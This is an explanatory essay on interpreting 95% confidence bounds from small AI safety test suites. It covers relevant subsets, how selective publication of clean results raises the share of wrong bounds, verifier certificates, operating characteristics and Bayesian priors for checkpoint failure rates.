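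Two papers by Scott Lee of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, both from February 2026, defend giving a probability to a single interval without a prior. In *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, Lee (2026) argues that refusing to do so would rule out many ordinary uses of probability. In one example, a patient tests positive for flu in an area where 10% of people have it. The test detects 75% of cases and gives a negative result for 98% of people without flu. The patient either has flu or doesn't, but a doctor can still sensibly use the calculated probability of 81% to choose a treatment. Similarly, someone who has computed 1,000 intervals and wants to know how many contain the true value has to use the 95% coverage rate.

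The flu example shows that a probability can apply to something already settled but unseen. That probability depends on the 10% prevalence, so if 1% of people had flu, a positive result from an equally accurate test would mean about a 27% chance of having it. A confidence bound's coverage corresponds to the test's accuracy, but the bound doesn't come with a prevalence, which here would be the share of comparable checkpoints with high failure rates.

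The companion paper, *Confidence as Forecast* (2026), treats confidence as a forecast of whether an interval is right and evaluates it with the Brier score. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the interval is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the submarine example, always forecasting 50% gives an average penalty of 0.25, while always asserting that the interval contains the hatch gives 0.50. A forecast based on the distance between the bubbles lowers the average penalty to 0.117. When the bubbles are 2.5 meters apart, for example, the best forecast is about 33%.

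Lee also answers the problem of nested intervals, arguing that someone looking at two intervals is using a combined method with its own coverage. In Lee's simulations, at least one of the two intervals contained the hatch 58.5% of the time, so the gap between them had some probability of containing it. But much of the objection remains, because the 50% for each interval holds only for someone who ignores the other.

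Lee allows a feature of the data to change the forecast only if it has the same effect on coverage at every possible true value. The distance between the bubbles qualifies because it affects coverage equally wherever the hatch is. If no such feature exists, Lee recommends the nominal level. Any other rule for varying the forecast would do better at some true values and worse at others, and choosing one would require something like a prior.

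The failure count on a safety suite does not qualify, because coverage given a clean result depends on the true failure rate: it is 100% for a checkpoint that fails on 2% of prompts and 0% for one that fails on 10%. Lee's rule therefore gives 95% for the clean run, the same forecast as before the test. The argument for 95% is also weaker here, because it assumes that coverage equals the nominal level at every true failure rate. Clopper–Pearson coverage on 50 prompts is 100% at a true rate of 2% and 95.5% at 6%, so 95% is not the best constant forecast at either rate. It is a conservative average over possible failure counts, including those that a reader who has seen the clean result knows did not occur.

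*Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science* (Rafi and Greenland, 2019) proposes calling the range a compatibility interval rather than a confidence interval, meaning the values that fit the data reasonably well if the model's assumptions hold. It measures poor fit by comparison with a run of heads from a fair coin. If a checkpoint with a given failure rate would complete the test without a failure with probability P, that result is as surprising as −log₂(P) heads in a row. This is about one and a half heads for a true failure rate of 2%, a little over four for 5.8%, and between seven and eight for 10%.

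This wording avoids the fallacy because it makes no claim about how probable any failure rate is. It also reminds readers that a surprising run with no failures may mean that an assumption was wrong, perhaps because the prompts were near copies of one another. Its drawback is that someone deciding on a release still has to judge how much trust compatibility justifies.

### Relevant subsets

The submarine example suggests a test of whether a confidence level can apply to a single result. The interval between the bubbles fails this test because the rescuers can tell when it is likely to miss the hatch. When the bubbles are half a meter apart, the rescuers know that such intervals contain the hatch about 5% of the time, wherever the hatch is.

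Ronald Fisher introduced the term "recognizable subset" in 1956 for a group of cases whose probabilities visibly differ from those of the whole collection. *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits* (Cousins, 2011) traces the idea from Fisher to a betting game that Robert Buehler published in 1959. In a simple example from David Cox, a laboratory picks at random between a precise instrument and a crude one for each measurement. An error margin averaged over both instruments is wrong for anyone who knows which one the laboratory used.

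In Buehler's game, Peter announces a 95% interval after each experiment. If he believes that each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, he should offer 19 to 1 odds against the interval being wrong. Paula sees the same data and knows no more than Peter about the true value. After each experiment, she decides whether to bet $1 that the interval is wrong, and she wins $19 if it is. She breaks even if she wins one bet in 20.

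Paula looks for a set of results in which coverage is below 95% for every possible true value. If the shortfall is always at least some fixed margin, the set is a relevant subset. If the shortfall can shrink toward zero, the set is only semi-relevant. If Paula bets against Peter's interval whenever the result falls in a relevant subset, she makes money in the long run whatever the true value is, so Peter's 95% cannot be the right figure for those results.

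Cousins, a particle physicist, applies the game to setting an upper limit on a quantity that can't be negative, such as the mass of a neutrino. The measurement has a normally distributed error with known standard deviation σ, so it can come out below zero. Adding 1.64σ to the measurement gives an upper limit with exactly 95% coverage at every true value. But if the measurement is below −1.64σ, the limit is negative and must be wrong, so Paula wins every time by betting only in those cases.

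She can also profit from less strange results. If she bets whenever the measurement is below zero, she wins at least 10% of her bets, twice what she needs to break even. If she bets whenever it is below 0.7σ, coverage for those measurements is at most 93.4%, so fair odds would be about 14 to 1, and Peter is still paying 19 to 1. The method's overall coverage is exactly 95%, but its coverage for low measurements is below 95% whatever the true value is.

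### When confidence can apply to a single case

A confidence level might be trustworthy when there are no relevant subsets to make it misleading. *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (Pawitan, Lee and Lee, 2021) develops this idea into a theory of confidence in one observed interval. In this theory, the confidence level is the price of a bet that pays $1 if the interval contains the true value. The price is acceptable if no one can build a "Dutch book" against it, which is a combination of bets that guarantees a profit.

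Buehler's Paula needed many rounds to profit. Pawitan and colleagues add a betting market in which many intelligent players see the same data and use the same model, so an opponent can profit from a single interval. In one example, each of two observations is equally likely to be an unknown whole number, one less than it, or one more than it. The interval from the smaller to the larger observation contains the unknown number 7 times in 9, so the nominal price of a bet that pays $1 if it does is about 78 cents. If the observations are 3 and 5, however, the unknown number must be 4, and the market price is $1. An opponent who buys the bet at 78 cents can then make a certain profit of 22 cents.

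By their main theorem, no relevant subsets exist if the confidence level comes from the full likelihood, which measures how well each possible value explains all the data. If coverage also equals the stated level, they hold that the confidence applies to the observed interval itself, without the analyst choosing a Bayesian prior.

This is the strongest non-Bayesian case for reading "95% confidence" as a statement about one result, but the theorem requires continuous data. Failure counts are whole numbers, so coverage cannot match the nominal level at every failure rate. Pawitan and colleagues discuss binomial data in an appendix, using two-sided intervals based on a compromise between counting and not counting the observed outcome in the tail probability. For samples of 10, 50 and 100, coverage moves above and below 95% without a consistent bias. These results are encouraging, but they are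 not a proof, and they concern a different interval from the Clopper–Pearson upper bound.

### Betting against the exact binomial bound

The Clopper–Pearson bound on 50 prompts is never below 5.8%, so every possible count gives a correct bound for a checkpoint with a failure rate of 1%. Coverage for this checkpoint is therefore 100% within any set of counts Paula chooses to bet on. A relevant subset must have coverage below 95% at every failure rate, so none exists for this bound. For the same reason, there is no semi-relevant subset with coverage that is too low.

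Suppose Paula bets $1 against the bound after every clean run. In 100 tests of a checkpoint with a true rate of 1%, she would bet about 60 times and lose about $60. In 100 tests of a checkpoint with a true rate of 6%, she would bet four or five times, win every bet, and make about $86. Since she doesn't know which kind she is testing, no strategy is sure to make her money.

Having no relevant subset with low coverage is meaningful only if a method also has its stated coverage, as the Clopper–Pearson bound does. Suppose an evaluator reported an upper bound of 1% after every clean run and the Clopper–Pearson bound otherwise. Every outcome would give a correct bound for checkpoints that fail on 1% of prompts or fewer, so this rule has no relevant subset with low coverage either. Yet its coverage at a true failure rate of 2% is only about 64%.

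Cousins raises a similar concern about attempts to repair the physicists' limit. One repair treats every negative measurement as zero, so the limit never falls below 1.64σ. Coverage is then 100% for all true values below 1.64σ, and no subset meets the formal definition of a relevant subset. Full coverage at even one true value is enough to ensure this, because Paula can no longer be sure of winning. Cousins does not accept that this fixes the original problem.

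After a run with no failures, the Wald interval has an upper limit of 0%, which supports his suspicion. Paula would win every bet against it unless the true rate were exactly zero. Because of that exception, the interval does not meet the formal definition, but the exception is not a reason to trust the interval.

The exception for the Clopper–Pearson bound is much larger, covering every failure rate from 0% to 5.8%. A developer hopes a safety-trained checkpoint's failure rate will be in that range, so Paula runs a real risk of losing.

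When some true values have full coverage, Cousins suggests excluding them and asking whether a relevant subset exists among the rest. For the binomial bound, this leaves only failure rates above 5.8%. The 5.8% bound from a clean run is then always wrong, and Paula always wins. But this test assumes its conclusion, because it excludes every failure rate for which that bound would be right. Cousins doubts that the restricted test is useful. It does show that Paula's bet depends entirely on whether a failure rate above 5.8% was plausible to begin with.

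### A bettor who knows similar checkpoints

In Buehler's game, Paula knows no more about the true value than Peter does, and Pawitan and colleagues likewise limit every player to the data and the model. Under these rules, a reader who sees no failures on 50 prompts and knows nothing else about the checkpoint can price a bet on the 5.8% bound at 95% without giving anyone a guaranteed profit. This is weaker than saying the bound has a 95% probability of being right.

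Reading 95% confidence as a 95% probability also requires an assumption about failure rates. Pawitan and colleagues show how to calculate the "implied prior" of a confidence method, meaning the weight it effectively gives each possible value before the data arrive. For the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, their formula gives a weight proportional to 1/(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. This weight rises by only about a tenth between 0% and 10%. A reader who accepts 95% as a probability after a run with no failures is therefore behaving as if a failure rate between 9% and 10% had been at least as likely beforehand as one between 0% and 1%.

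People who work with a family of models usually have other evidence about a new model's failure rate. Suppose a developer has measured earlier checkpoints from the same training process on much larger suites. If nearly all of them failed on about 10% of prompts, a bettor who knew this would bet against the 5.8% bound after a clean run and expect to win most of the time. If nearly all of them failed on fewer than 1%, the bettor would gladly pay 95 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the bound holds. Both bets are consistent with the Clopper–Pearson method being correct, because they rely on evidence about p that the method does not use. A posterior probability is the usual way to combine that evidence with the count.

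Pawitan and colleagues acknowledge that a market cannot settle on a price when players know that they hold different information. A developer with years of internal test results and an outside reader with only the published count are in that position, so they may reasonably differ in how much they trust the same 5.8% bound.

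## How often a passing result comes with a wrong bound

Outside readers usually see a bound only if the checkpoint did well. A developer with no failures on 50 prompts can announce the result, while a developer with three failures may go back to training and publish nothing. The 95% guarantee covers all tests, including those that lead to no claim and therefore to no wrong claim. If few tests lead to a claim, errors can make up a large share of the published claims.

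### Dividing the error rate by the pass rate

Let δ be the highest probability with which a method gives a wrong bound, which is 5% for a 95% method. Let P be the probability that a test ends in a published claim. Every wrong claim is also a published claim, so

share of published claims that are wrong = (probability of a wrong claim)/P ≤ δ/P.

If half of all tests end in a claim, at most 10% of the claims are wrong. If a tenth do, the limit is 50%. If 5% or fewer do, the limit is 100%, so every published claim could be wrong.

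*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) proves this inequality for AI systems that either issue a certificate or abstain, and shows that no better bound is possible when P is at or below δ. For example, a procedure could ignore the data, issue a false claim at random in 5% of tests, and issue nothing in the rest. Its error rate would be within the 5% limit for a 95% method, but every claim it issued would be wrong.

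A slightly sharper limit comes from medical statistics. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, use a result by Sorić, which translates to checkpoints as follows. For a given pass rate, the share of wrong bounds is largest if every good checkpoint passes, because then all the failed tests belong to bad checkpoints and there are as many bad ones as possible. The limit is

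(1 − P)/P × δ/(1 − δ).

At a pass rate of 30%, this gives 12%, compared with 17% from δ/P. Schimmack and Bartoš applied it to p-values from 6,056 abstracts of clinical trials in five medical journals, and estimated that at most 13% of the statistically significant results were false positives, with a 95% interval from 8% to 21%. Journals prefer to publish significant results, so Schimmack and Bartoš couldn't get P by counting them and instead estimated it with a model of the selection. Readers of published safety results have the same problem, because tests with bad results may never be published.

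### A population of 1,000 checkpoints

Suppose developers test 1,000 checkpoints on 50 prompts each. The true failure rate is 6% for 900 of the checkpoints and 1% for the other 100. The developers publish only the results with no failures, each with the 5.8% bound.

Each of the 900 worse checkpoints has a 4.5% chance of passing, so about 41 of them pass, along with about 60 of the 100 better ones. The bound is wrong only for the 41 worse checkpoints, so about 40% of the published bounds are wrong.

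If the developers had published a bound for every test, only about 4% would have been wrong, which is consistent with the method's guarantee. Publishing only clean results removes 899 correct bounds and none of the wrong ones.

The share of wrong bounds depends on how many bad checkpoints there are and on how bad they are:

| Checkpoints tested | Tests passed | Wrong bounds, share of all tests | Wrong bounds, share of passes | Limit from δ/P |
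|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at 6%, 10% at 1% | 10.1% | 4.1% | 40% | 49% |
| 90% at 8%, 10% at 1% | 7.4% | 1.4% | 19% | 67% |
| 90% at 10%, 10% at 1% | 6.5% | 0.5% | 7% | 77% |
| 10% at 6%, 90% at 1% | 54.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 9% |

If the original proportions are reversed, fewer than 1% of the passing bounds are wrong. A developer whose checkpoints are mostly good can therefore publish only the passing results and rarely mislead anyone.

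If the worse group fails on 10% of prompts instead of 6%, the share of wrong bounds falls to 7%, because such checkpoints pass only about once in 200 tests. The δ/P limit, however, rises from 49% to 77%, because the only thing it uses from the data is the share of tests passed, which is now lower. The limit describes a worst case in which bad checkpoints pass as often as the method allows. A high δ/P therefore means a weak guarantee, but the actual share of wrong bounds may still be low.

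In most of these errors, therefore, the true rate is only a little above the reported bound. If the failure rates above 5.8% were spread evenly, half of the wrong bounds would belong to checkpoints with true rates between 5.8% and 7.1%, and nine-tenths to checkpoints with true rates below 10%. Many decisions would be the same whether the true rate was 5.8% or 7%.

This reassuring result depends on the prompts being independent. Suppose the 50 prompts come from ten templates, and the five prompts from each template always pass or fail together. A checkpoint with a 10% failure rate then passes 35% of the time instead of 0.5%. In the population where 90% of checkpoints have that rate, the share of passing results with a wrong bound rises from 7% to 78%. Each of those bounds is more than four percentage points below the true rate.

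As with Lee's flu test, how often a positive result from a significance test is wrong depends on prevalence. *P-values* (2016) gives the example of a field in which 1% of the effects researchers look for are real, tests detect 80% of the real ones, and 5% of tests of nonexistent effects come out positive. In that field, 86% of reported discoveries are false.

### Balaji's certificates for reasoning verifiers

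Balaji studied a different kind of claim that also depends on few labels and is also withheld when the data are bad. A language model solves a problem by writing out its reasoning, and a verifier scores how likely the answer is to be correct. The operator accepts answers that score above a threshold without further checks. The claim, called a certificate, is that the error rate among accepted answers is at or below a target, with 90% confidence (δ = 10%).

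To get a certificate, the operator grades a set of calibration problems and ranks the answers by score. The procedure then computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for the answers above each of up to 20 possible thresholds and chooses the lowest threshold whose bound meets the target. It divides the 10% allowance for error among the bounds, which makes each one much stricter. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure issues no certificate.

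The experiments used seven open-weight models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, five kinds of verifier score and about 37,000 graded solutions. The certificates covered GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and used 67 to 158 calibration problems per model. Balaji chose that range to match what an expert could grade by hand. When the target was three-quarters of the model's ordinary error rate, the procedure issued a certificate in at most 10% of calibration draws for 15 of the 21 main combinations of model and score. For those 15, P is no larger than δ, so the guarantee would hold even if every issued certificate were wrong.

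It is hard to tell from real data whether the bounds were wrong, because the test sets are too small. Balaji therefore simulated verifier scores from normal distributions, where the true error rate above any threshold is known, and drew 20,000 calibration sets in each of eight settings. Five of the settings are below. The verifier's accuracy is the probability that it scores a correct answer above an incorrect one.

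| Ordinary error rate | Target | Calibration problems | Verifier accuracy | Certificates issued | Wrong, share of all draws | Wrong, share of issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 12% | 154 | 82% | 56% | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 12% | 154 | 71% | 11% | 0.18% | 1.6% |
| 16% | 8% | 154 | 71% | 0.5% | 0.26% | 52% |
| 22% | 11% | 78 | 76% | 0.4% | 0.25% | 69% |
| 9% | 4.5% | 153 | 66% | 2 of 20,000 | 0.01% | both |

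In every setting, the certificate was wrong in at most 0.3% of all draws, far below the permitted 10%, so the procedure is extremely cautious by the usual standard. But with 78 problems and an 11% target, 69% of the certificates it issued were wrong, because very few calibration sets could support a certificate and most of those that did were lucky draws.

In the first row, which has a good verifier and a looser target, the procedure issued certificates more than half the time, and about one in 300 of them was wrong. The δ/P limit there is about 18%, so the certificates were far more reliable than the guarantee required.

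Most of the wrong certificates missed the target by a small amount. In the seven settings with enough wrong certificates to measure, their median true error rate was 4% to 12% above the target, in relative terms. For the 11% target, that means a true rate of about 12%. In one wrong certificate in ten, the true rate exceeded the target by at least 13% to 28%, depending on the setting. The remaining setting had only two wrong certificates, too few to generalize from, with true rates 54% and 63% above the target.

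Balaji also tested a procedure that issues certificates more often. It fixes the thresholds in advance using separate data and tests them in a set order, so it doesn't have to divide the error allowance among them. With a 12% target and a 71% accurate verifier, it issued certificates in 40% of draws instead of 11%, but the share that were wrong rose from 1.6% to about 10%, going by Balaji's figures. With the 8% target, it issued certificates in 12% of draws instead of 0.5%, and the share that were wrong fell from 52% to about 18%. A higher pass rate always lowers the δ/P limit, but the actual share of wrong claims can rise or fall.

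Two further experiments tested situations after certification that the guarantee does not cover. In the first, the operator sampled 32 solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest score. The error rate among accepted answers rose to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the target in three of the four combinations that issued certificates often enough to measure. In the second, Balaji applied the thresholds to other benchmarks. The error rate exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier.

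### What carries over to safety suites

The inequality itself applies unchanged to safety suites. It requires only a method with a known error rate and a rule under which some tests lead to no claim. A developer who publishes clean results and withholds the others is following such a rule, even if unintentionally.

Balaji's percentages don't apply to a 50-prompt safety suite. In the simulation, the threshold depends on the calibration data, so different draws certify different sets of answers, and the same verifier can receive both right and wrong certificates. On the safety suite, every clean run gives the same bound, so the bounds from one checkpoint's clean runs are either all right or all wrong. A figure such as 40% or 69% can arise only across checkpoints with different failure rates, and nobody has published the distribution of those rates.

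Balaji's procedure also divided its error allowance among 20 thresholds, which gave it a large safety margin. A plain 50-prompt suite has no such margin. For a checkpoint with a failure rate of 6%, the method gives a wrong bound in 4.5% of tests, close to the full 5% allowed. A safety suite could therefore produce a high share of wrong bounds at pass rates well above the 0.4% or 0.5% at which Balaji's certificates became unreliable, as happens in the population with a 10% pass rate.

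The sizes of the overshoots come from assumed normal distributions, so they are no more likely to hold elsewhere. Their general pattern is more likely to hold, because in both settings the chance of passing falls quickly as the true rate rises above the limit. The evidence is also narrow because the models were small by current standards and all the certificates were for one set of mathematics problems.

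### Did validity promise anything about published claims?

Balaji insists that these results are no argument against validity, which concerns all calibration draws, including those that end in abstention. Nobody who proved a method valid said how often the claims it issues would be right. Balaji is criticizing people who read the guarantee as applying to issued claims alone.

Validity is still useful to a regulator who wants to limit the total number of false assurances, because a valid method keeps them to about 50 per 1,000 tests. Someone deciding whether to deploy one of the 101 passing checkpoints needs to know what share of those have wrong bounds. Here it is 41 out of 101, and validity doesn't control that share.

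Statisticians who study claims chosen after seeing the data disagree about whether a method should control coverage overall or among cases that share the same selection. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, argue for the second. In their example, officials try several programs and adopt the one with the best result. A standard correction for multiple comparisons gives intervals that are right 98% of the time overall, but it is overconfident when the officials have picked an inferior program, where the intervals are right only 81% of the time. Neufeld and colleagues accept that others may reasonably prefer overall coverage, partly because conditional coverage can be so demanding that a method has almost no power left.

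Clean safety results are an extreme case of that problem. Every clean run gives the same bound. To have 95% coverage among clean results, that bound would have to be at least as high as every possible failure rate, so it would have to be 100%.

A looser pass mark helps a little. Suppose the developer publishes whenever 50 prompts produce two failures or fewer. For 95% coverage among passing tests, the bounds for zero, one and two failures must rise from 5.8%, 9.1% and 12.1% to 9.6%, 44% and 100%. The 100% bound is useless, but it is needed because a very bad checkpoint that passed would almost certainly have had exactly two failures. Conditional coverage is therefore not a practical replacement for the Clopper–Pearson bound on suites of this size.

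Another objection is to the population figures themselves. In *TragiComedy hour* (2016), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo criticizes the common argument that a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true because it was drawn at random from a pool in which half are true. She calls this a "fallacious instantiation of probabilities" and adds that something else is almost always known about the hypothesis. Mayo and Morey (2017), in *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, conclude that such base rates are irrelevant for evaluating statistical tests and distract from the evidence.

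Mayo is right that the 40% figure for the pool does not give the probability for a single checkpoint, just as 95% coverage does not give the probability that one particular bound is right. Other evidence about a checkpoint may show that it is very different from the average member of the pool. But the figure still correctly describes the pool, and that matters to a company or regulator whose policy is to release whatever passes, because such a policy can produce many wrong assurances even when the test is sound.

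### Reporting pass rates at stated failure rates

Balaji proposes reporting, alongside the other results, how often the procedure issues a certificate, and treating the guarantee as uninformative about issued certificates if that rate is at or below δ. For a safety suite, the pass rate depends on the unknown failure rate, so an evaluator has to report the pass rate for several possible failure rates.

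The calculation requires no data. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, give the exact formula in a study of AI systems that act only when their predictions seem reliable enough. They distinguish the validity of a certificate from its availability, which is the probability of getting one. For a claim that the failure rate is at or below some limit:

1. Find the largest number of failures for which the Clopper–Pearson bound still meets the limit. This is the pass mark.
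2. For each true failure rate of interest, add up the binomial probabilities of all counts from zero to the pass mark.

Priye and colleagues compared the formula with simulations in 432 cases, and the two differed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. In one of their examples, where the limit is 10%, a system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 labeled cases for an 80% chance of a certificate.

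For a limit of 6%, the pass mark on 50 prompts is zero failures, and on 150 prompts it is four. These are the resulting pass rates:

| True failure rate | 50 prompts, no failures | 150 prompts, up to 4 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.5% | 98.2% |
| 2% | 36.4% | 81.7% |
| 4% | 13.0% | 28.0% |
| 6% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 8% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Passing either test supports the claim that "the failure rate is below 6%, with 95% confidence", but the longer test is better at separating good checkpoints from bad ones. In the population where 90% of checkpoints have a failure rate of 8% and the rest 1%, the longer test reduces the share of wrong claims among passes from 19% to 5%. If the bad checkpoints have a failure rate of 6% instead, the share falls only from 40% to 31%, because a checkpoint at the limit still passes the longer test about one time in 20.

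Manufacturers have long used this kind of table. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests some items from a batch to decide whether to accept all of it. The operating characteristic is the probability of acceptance as a function of the proportion of defective items. *Optimal Accelerated Life Testing Sampling Plan Design* (2026) follows the standard practice of choosing a plan that limits two risks at stated defect rates. The producer's risk is the probability of rejecting a good batch, and the consumer's risk is the probability of accepting a bad one. For the 50-prompt test, "95% confidence" refers only to the consumer's risk, which is 4.5% at a failure rate of 6%. The producer's risk is 39.5% at a failure rate of 1%.

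Kaur has published similar figures for safety suites. A checkpoint that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 59.4% chance of a clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, and a 73.1% chance on the 313 of StrongREJECT. Kaur calls this chance the "false-certification probability", which is easy to misread as the share of certified checkpoints that have the stated failure rate. That share can be much higher or lower. Kaur's proposed reporting template avoids this confusion by including both how often the procedure finds harm in a model known to be unsafe and how often it finds harm in an acceptable one. Few developers are close to supplying either figure. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials.

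Pass rates alone still don't tell a reader what share of passing bounds are wrong. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) sets out the missing part in a discussion of automated security checks, under the heading that acceptance is distinct from truth. If π is the share of proposed claims that are correct, v the probability that the check accepts a correct one and f the probability that it accepts an incorrect one, then the share of accepted claims that are correct is

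πv/(πv + (1 − π)f).

With π = 10%, v = 60.5% and f = 4.5%, this gives the 60% share of correct bounds among passing results in the population of 1,000 checkpoints. The values of v and f come from the operating characteristic, but π has to be measured on the population in question. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* adds that these measurements must include hard negative cases and abstentions.

A developer who doesn't know π can at least publish how many checkpoints it tested and how many passed. If 22 out of 40 passed, Sorić's formula gives an upper limit of about 4% on the share of passing results with wrong bounds. If 4 passed, the limit is 47%. Both limits are estimates, because 40 tests measure a pass rate only roughly. They also assume that the developer tested each checkpoint once and counted every test.

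## Using prior evidence about similar checkpoints

If a checkpoint has no failures on 50 prompts, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate is 5.8%, but the bound's coverage doesn't give the probability that this checkpoint's rate is that low. That probability depends on how common higher rates are among comparable checkpoints. A prior expresses this as a probability distribution for the failure rate p before the test, and Bayes' theorem combines it with the failure count. The result gives the probability that this checkpoint's rate is below any chosen value, but it can be badly wrong if the prior is wrong.

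### From a prior to a posterior

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior weight of each value of p by the probability of the observed count at that value, then rescales the products so that they total 1. The rescaled weights form the posterior distribution. For failure rates the usual prior is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), with mean a/(a + b) and a density proportional to

p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1).

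The probability of k failures in n prompts is proportional to p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k). Multiplying the two adds the exponents:

p^(a + k − 1) · (1 − p)^(b + n − k − 1).

If the prior on the failure rate is Beta(a, b), the posterior after k failures in n tests is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so each failure adds one to a and each pass adds one to b. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value with 95% of the posterior below it. If a = 1 and there are no failures, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(b + n)).

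Suppose the failure rates of a developer's checkpoints follow Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Of 1,000 such checkpoints, about 664 would pass 50 prompts without a failure. The failure rates of those 664 follow the posterior, Beta(1, 149). Its 95% upper bound is 2.0%, so about 631 of them have a failure rate below 2.0% and about 33 have a higher one.

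The same argument works for every other count, so the posterior bound is right 95% of the time among checkpoints with the same number of failures. No useful bound has this property without a prior. The posterior bound remains right 95% of the time if the developer publishes only clean results, because it is already right that often within that group. The same calculation, with a prior that allowed only two failure rates, gave the 40% share of wrong bounds in the earlier population of 6% and 1% checkpoints.

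This works only if the prior matches the real spread across checkpoints. If the checkpoints actually follow Beta(1, 24), with a mean of 4%, the 2.0% bound is right in only 77% of clean runs. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors partly for this reason. They accept that an informative prior can give tighter intervals, but argue that the necessary information is usually unavailable or unreliable.

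### How much the prior contributes

These are the 95% upper bounds that four priors give before the test and after it:

| Prior | Before the test | 0 failures in 50 | 1 failure in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 95% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 99.4% | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 3.0% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| Beta(10, 90) | 15.3% | 10.3% | 11.1% |

With the Beta(1, 99) prior, the upper bound was 3.0% before the first prompt, and the whole test lowers it by one percentage point. This prior is equivalent to a uniform prior updated on 98 prompts without a failure, so it counts for about twice as much as the actual suite. With this prior, the upper bound after one failure is smaller than the upper bound any of the other priors gives after no failures.

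A uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the checkpoint fails on more than half of all prompts, so it is less neutral than it looks. It can also produce a bound that is too low. If failure rates in a family of checkpoints follow Beta(10, 90), with a mean of 10%, the true rate is below the uniform prior's 5.7% bound in only about a third of runs with no failures.

A bad result can show that a prior is too optimistic. Suppose a checkpoint fails on 5 of 50 prompts. The Beta(1, 99) prior then gives an upper bound of 6.9%, which is below the observed rate of 10%, while Clopper–Pearson gives 19.9%. Under that prior, five or more failures would occur in only 0.4% of runs, so the evaluator has good reason to doubt it. A run with no failures gives no such reason, because about two-thirds of runs would have none under that prior.

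### Pooling earlier checkpoints

An evaluator can use results from earlier checkpoints to estimate the prior for a new checkpoint's failure rate. A hierarchical model treats each checkpoint's failure rate as a draw from a shared distribution, whose center and spread are unknown and have their own priors. Fitting the model to all the results together estimates this distribution, which acts as the prior for the new checkpoint. This approach, called partial pooling, pulls the new estimate toward the earlier rates, and the pull is stronger when those rates are similar to each other.

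*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a software package from the UK AI Security Institute that fits such models to AI evaluations. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where they consider standard methods unreliable. One demonstration compares two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on four coding and reasoning benchmarks with 257 to 3,498 questions each. Another covers four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks, with ten attempts per task. Each task has little data, but the whole dataset has 11,650 observations. Neither demonstration resembles one new checkpoint with 50 clean prompts. The paper mentions predicting a model's results from another model in the same family only as a possible extension.

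The priors in their demonstrations would also need changing for a safety suite. The package works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the two-model comparison gives the overall average a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This prior puts 95% of the probability between 12% and 88%, which is sensible for benchmark scores, but it gives failure rates below 1% a probability of only a few in a million. With that prior alone, 50 prompts with no failures would give an upper bound of about 11%, nearly twice the Clopper–Pearson bound.

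The prior for the spread between models carries the opposite risk. It has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, roughly the difference between failure rates of 1% and 1.1%. An evaluator who copied it would assume that a new checkpoint was very unlikely to fail on 10% of prompts if its relatives failed on 1%. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before using it, which should reveal both problems.

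Most evidence that pooling helps on small AI evaluations comes from comparisons of stability. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three other methods, including a bootstrap that resamples groups of related results. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning effort helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the estimates from that bootstrap. This stability is useful, but a strong prior makes estimates stable even when the prior is wrong.

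A strong prior can also end a test too soon. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) introduces optstop, a package that stops collecting data once a Bayesian interval is narrow enough. With a Beta(1, 99) prior and a target width of four percentage points, such a rule could stop the test before the first prompt, because the prior's 95% interval is already 3.6 points wide.

### Empirical Bayes and its robust version

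Empirical Bayes is a simpler form of pooling that estimates a and b directly from earlier results and then treats them as known. If m is the average failure rate across checkpoints and v is the variance of their true rates, matching the mean and variance of a beta distribution gives

a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1, and a = m(a + b).

Estimating v is difficult because observed rates vary by chance even when the true rates are identical. At a failure rate of 1%, the variance due to chance is about twice that of the Beta(1, 99) distribution with 50 prompts, and about a twentieth of it with 2,000. Earlier checkpoints can therefore support a useful prior if the developer tested them on large suites, but results from a few small suites provide little information about how much checkpoints differ.

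The shape of the assumed distribution also affects coverage. When estimating many effects at once, such as those of neighborhoods on children's later incomes, the standard method assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020) show in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* that if this assumption is wrong, nominal 95% intervals can cover as few as 74% of the true effects. Their robust version widens the intervals enough to restore 95% coverage for any distribution with the same variance. In the neighborhood data, the robust intervals were still only 12% to 25% as long, on average, as intervals that used each neighborhood's data alone.

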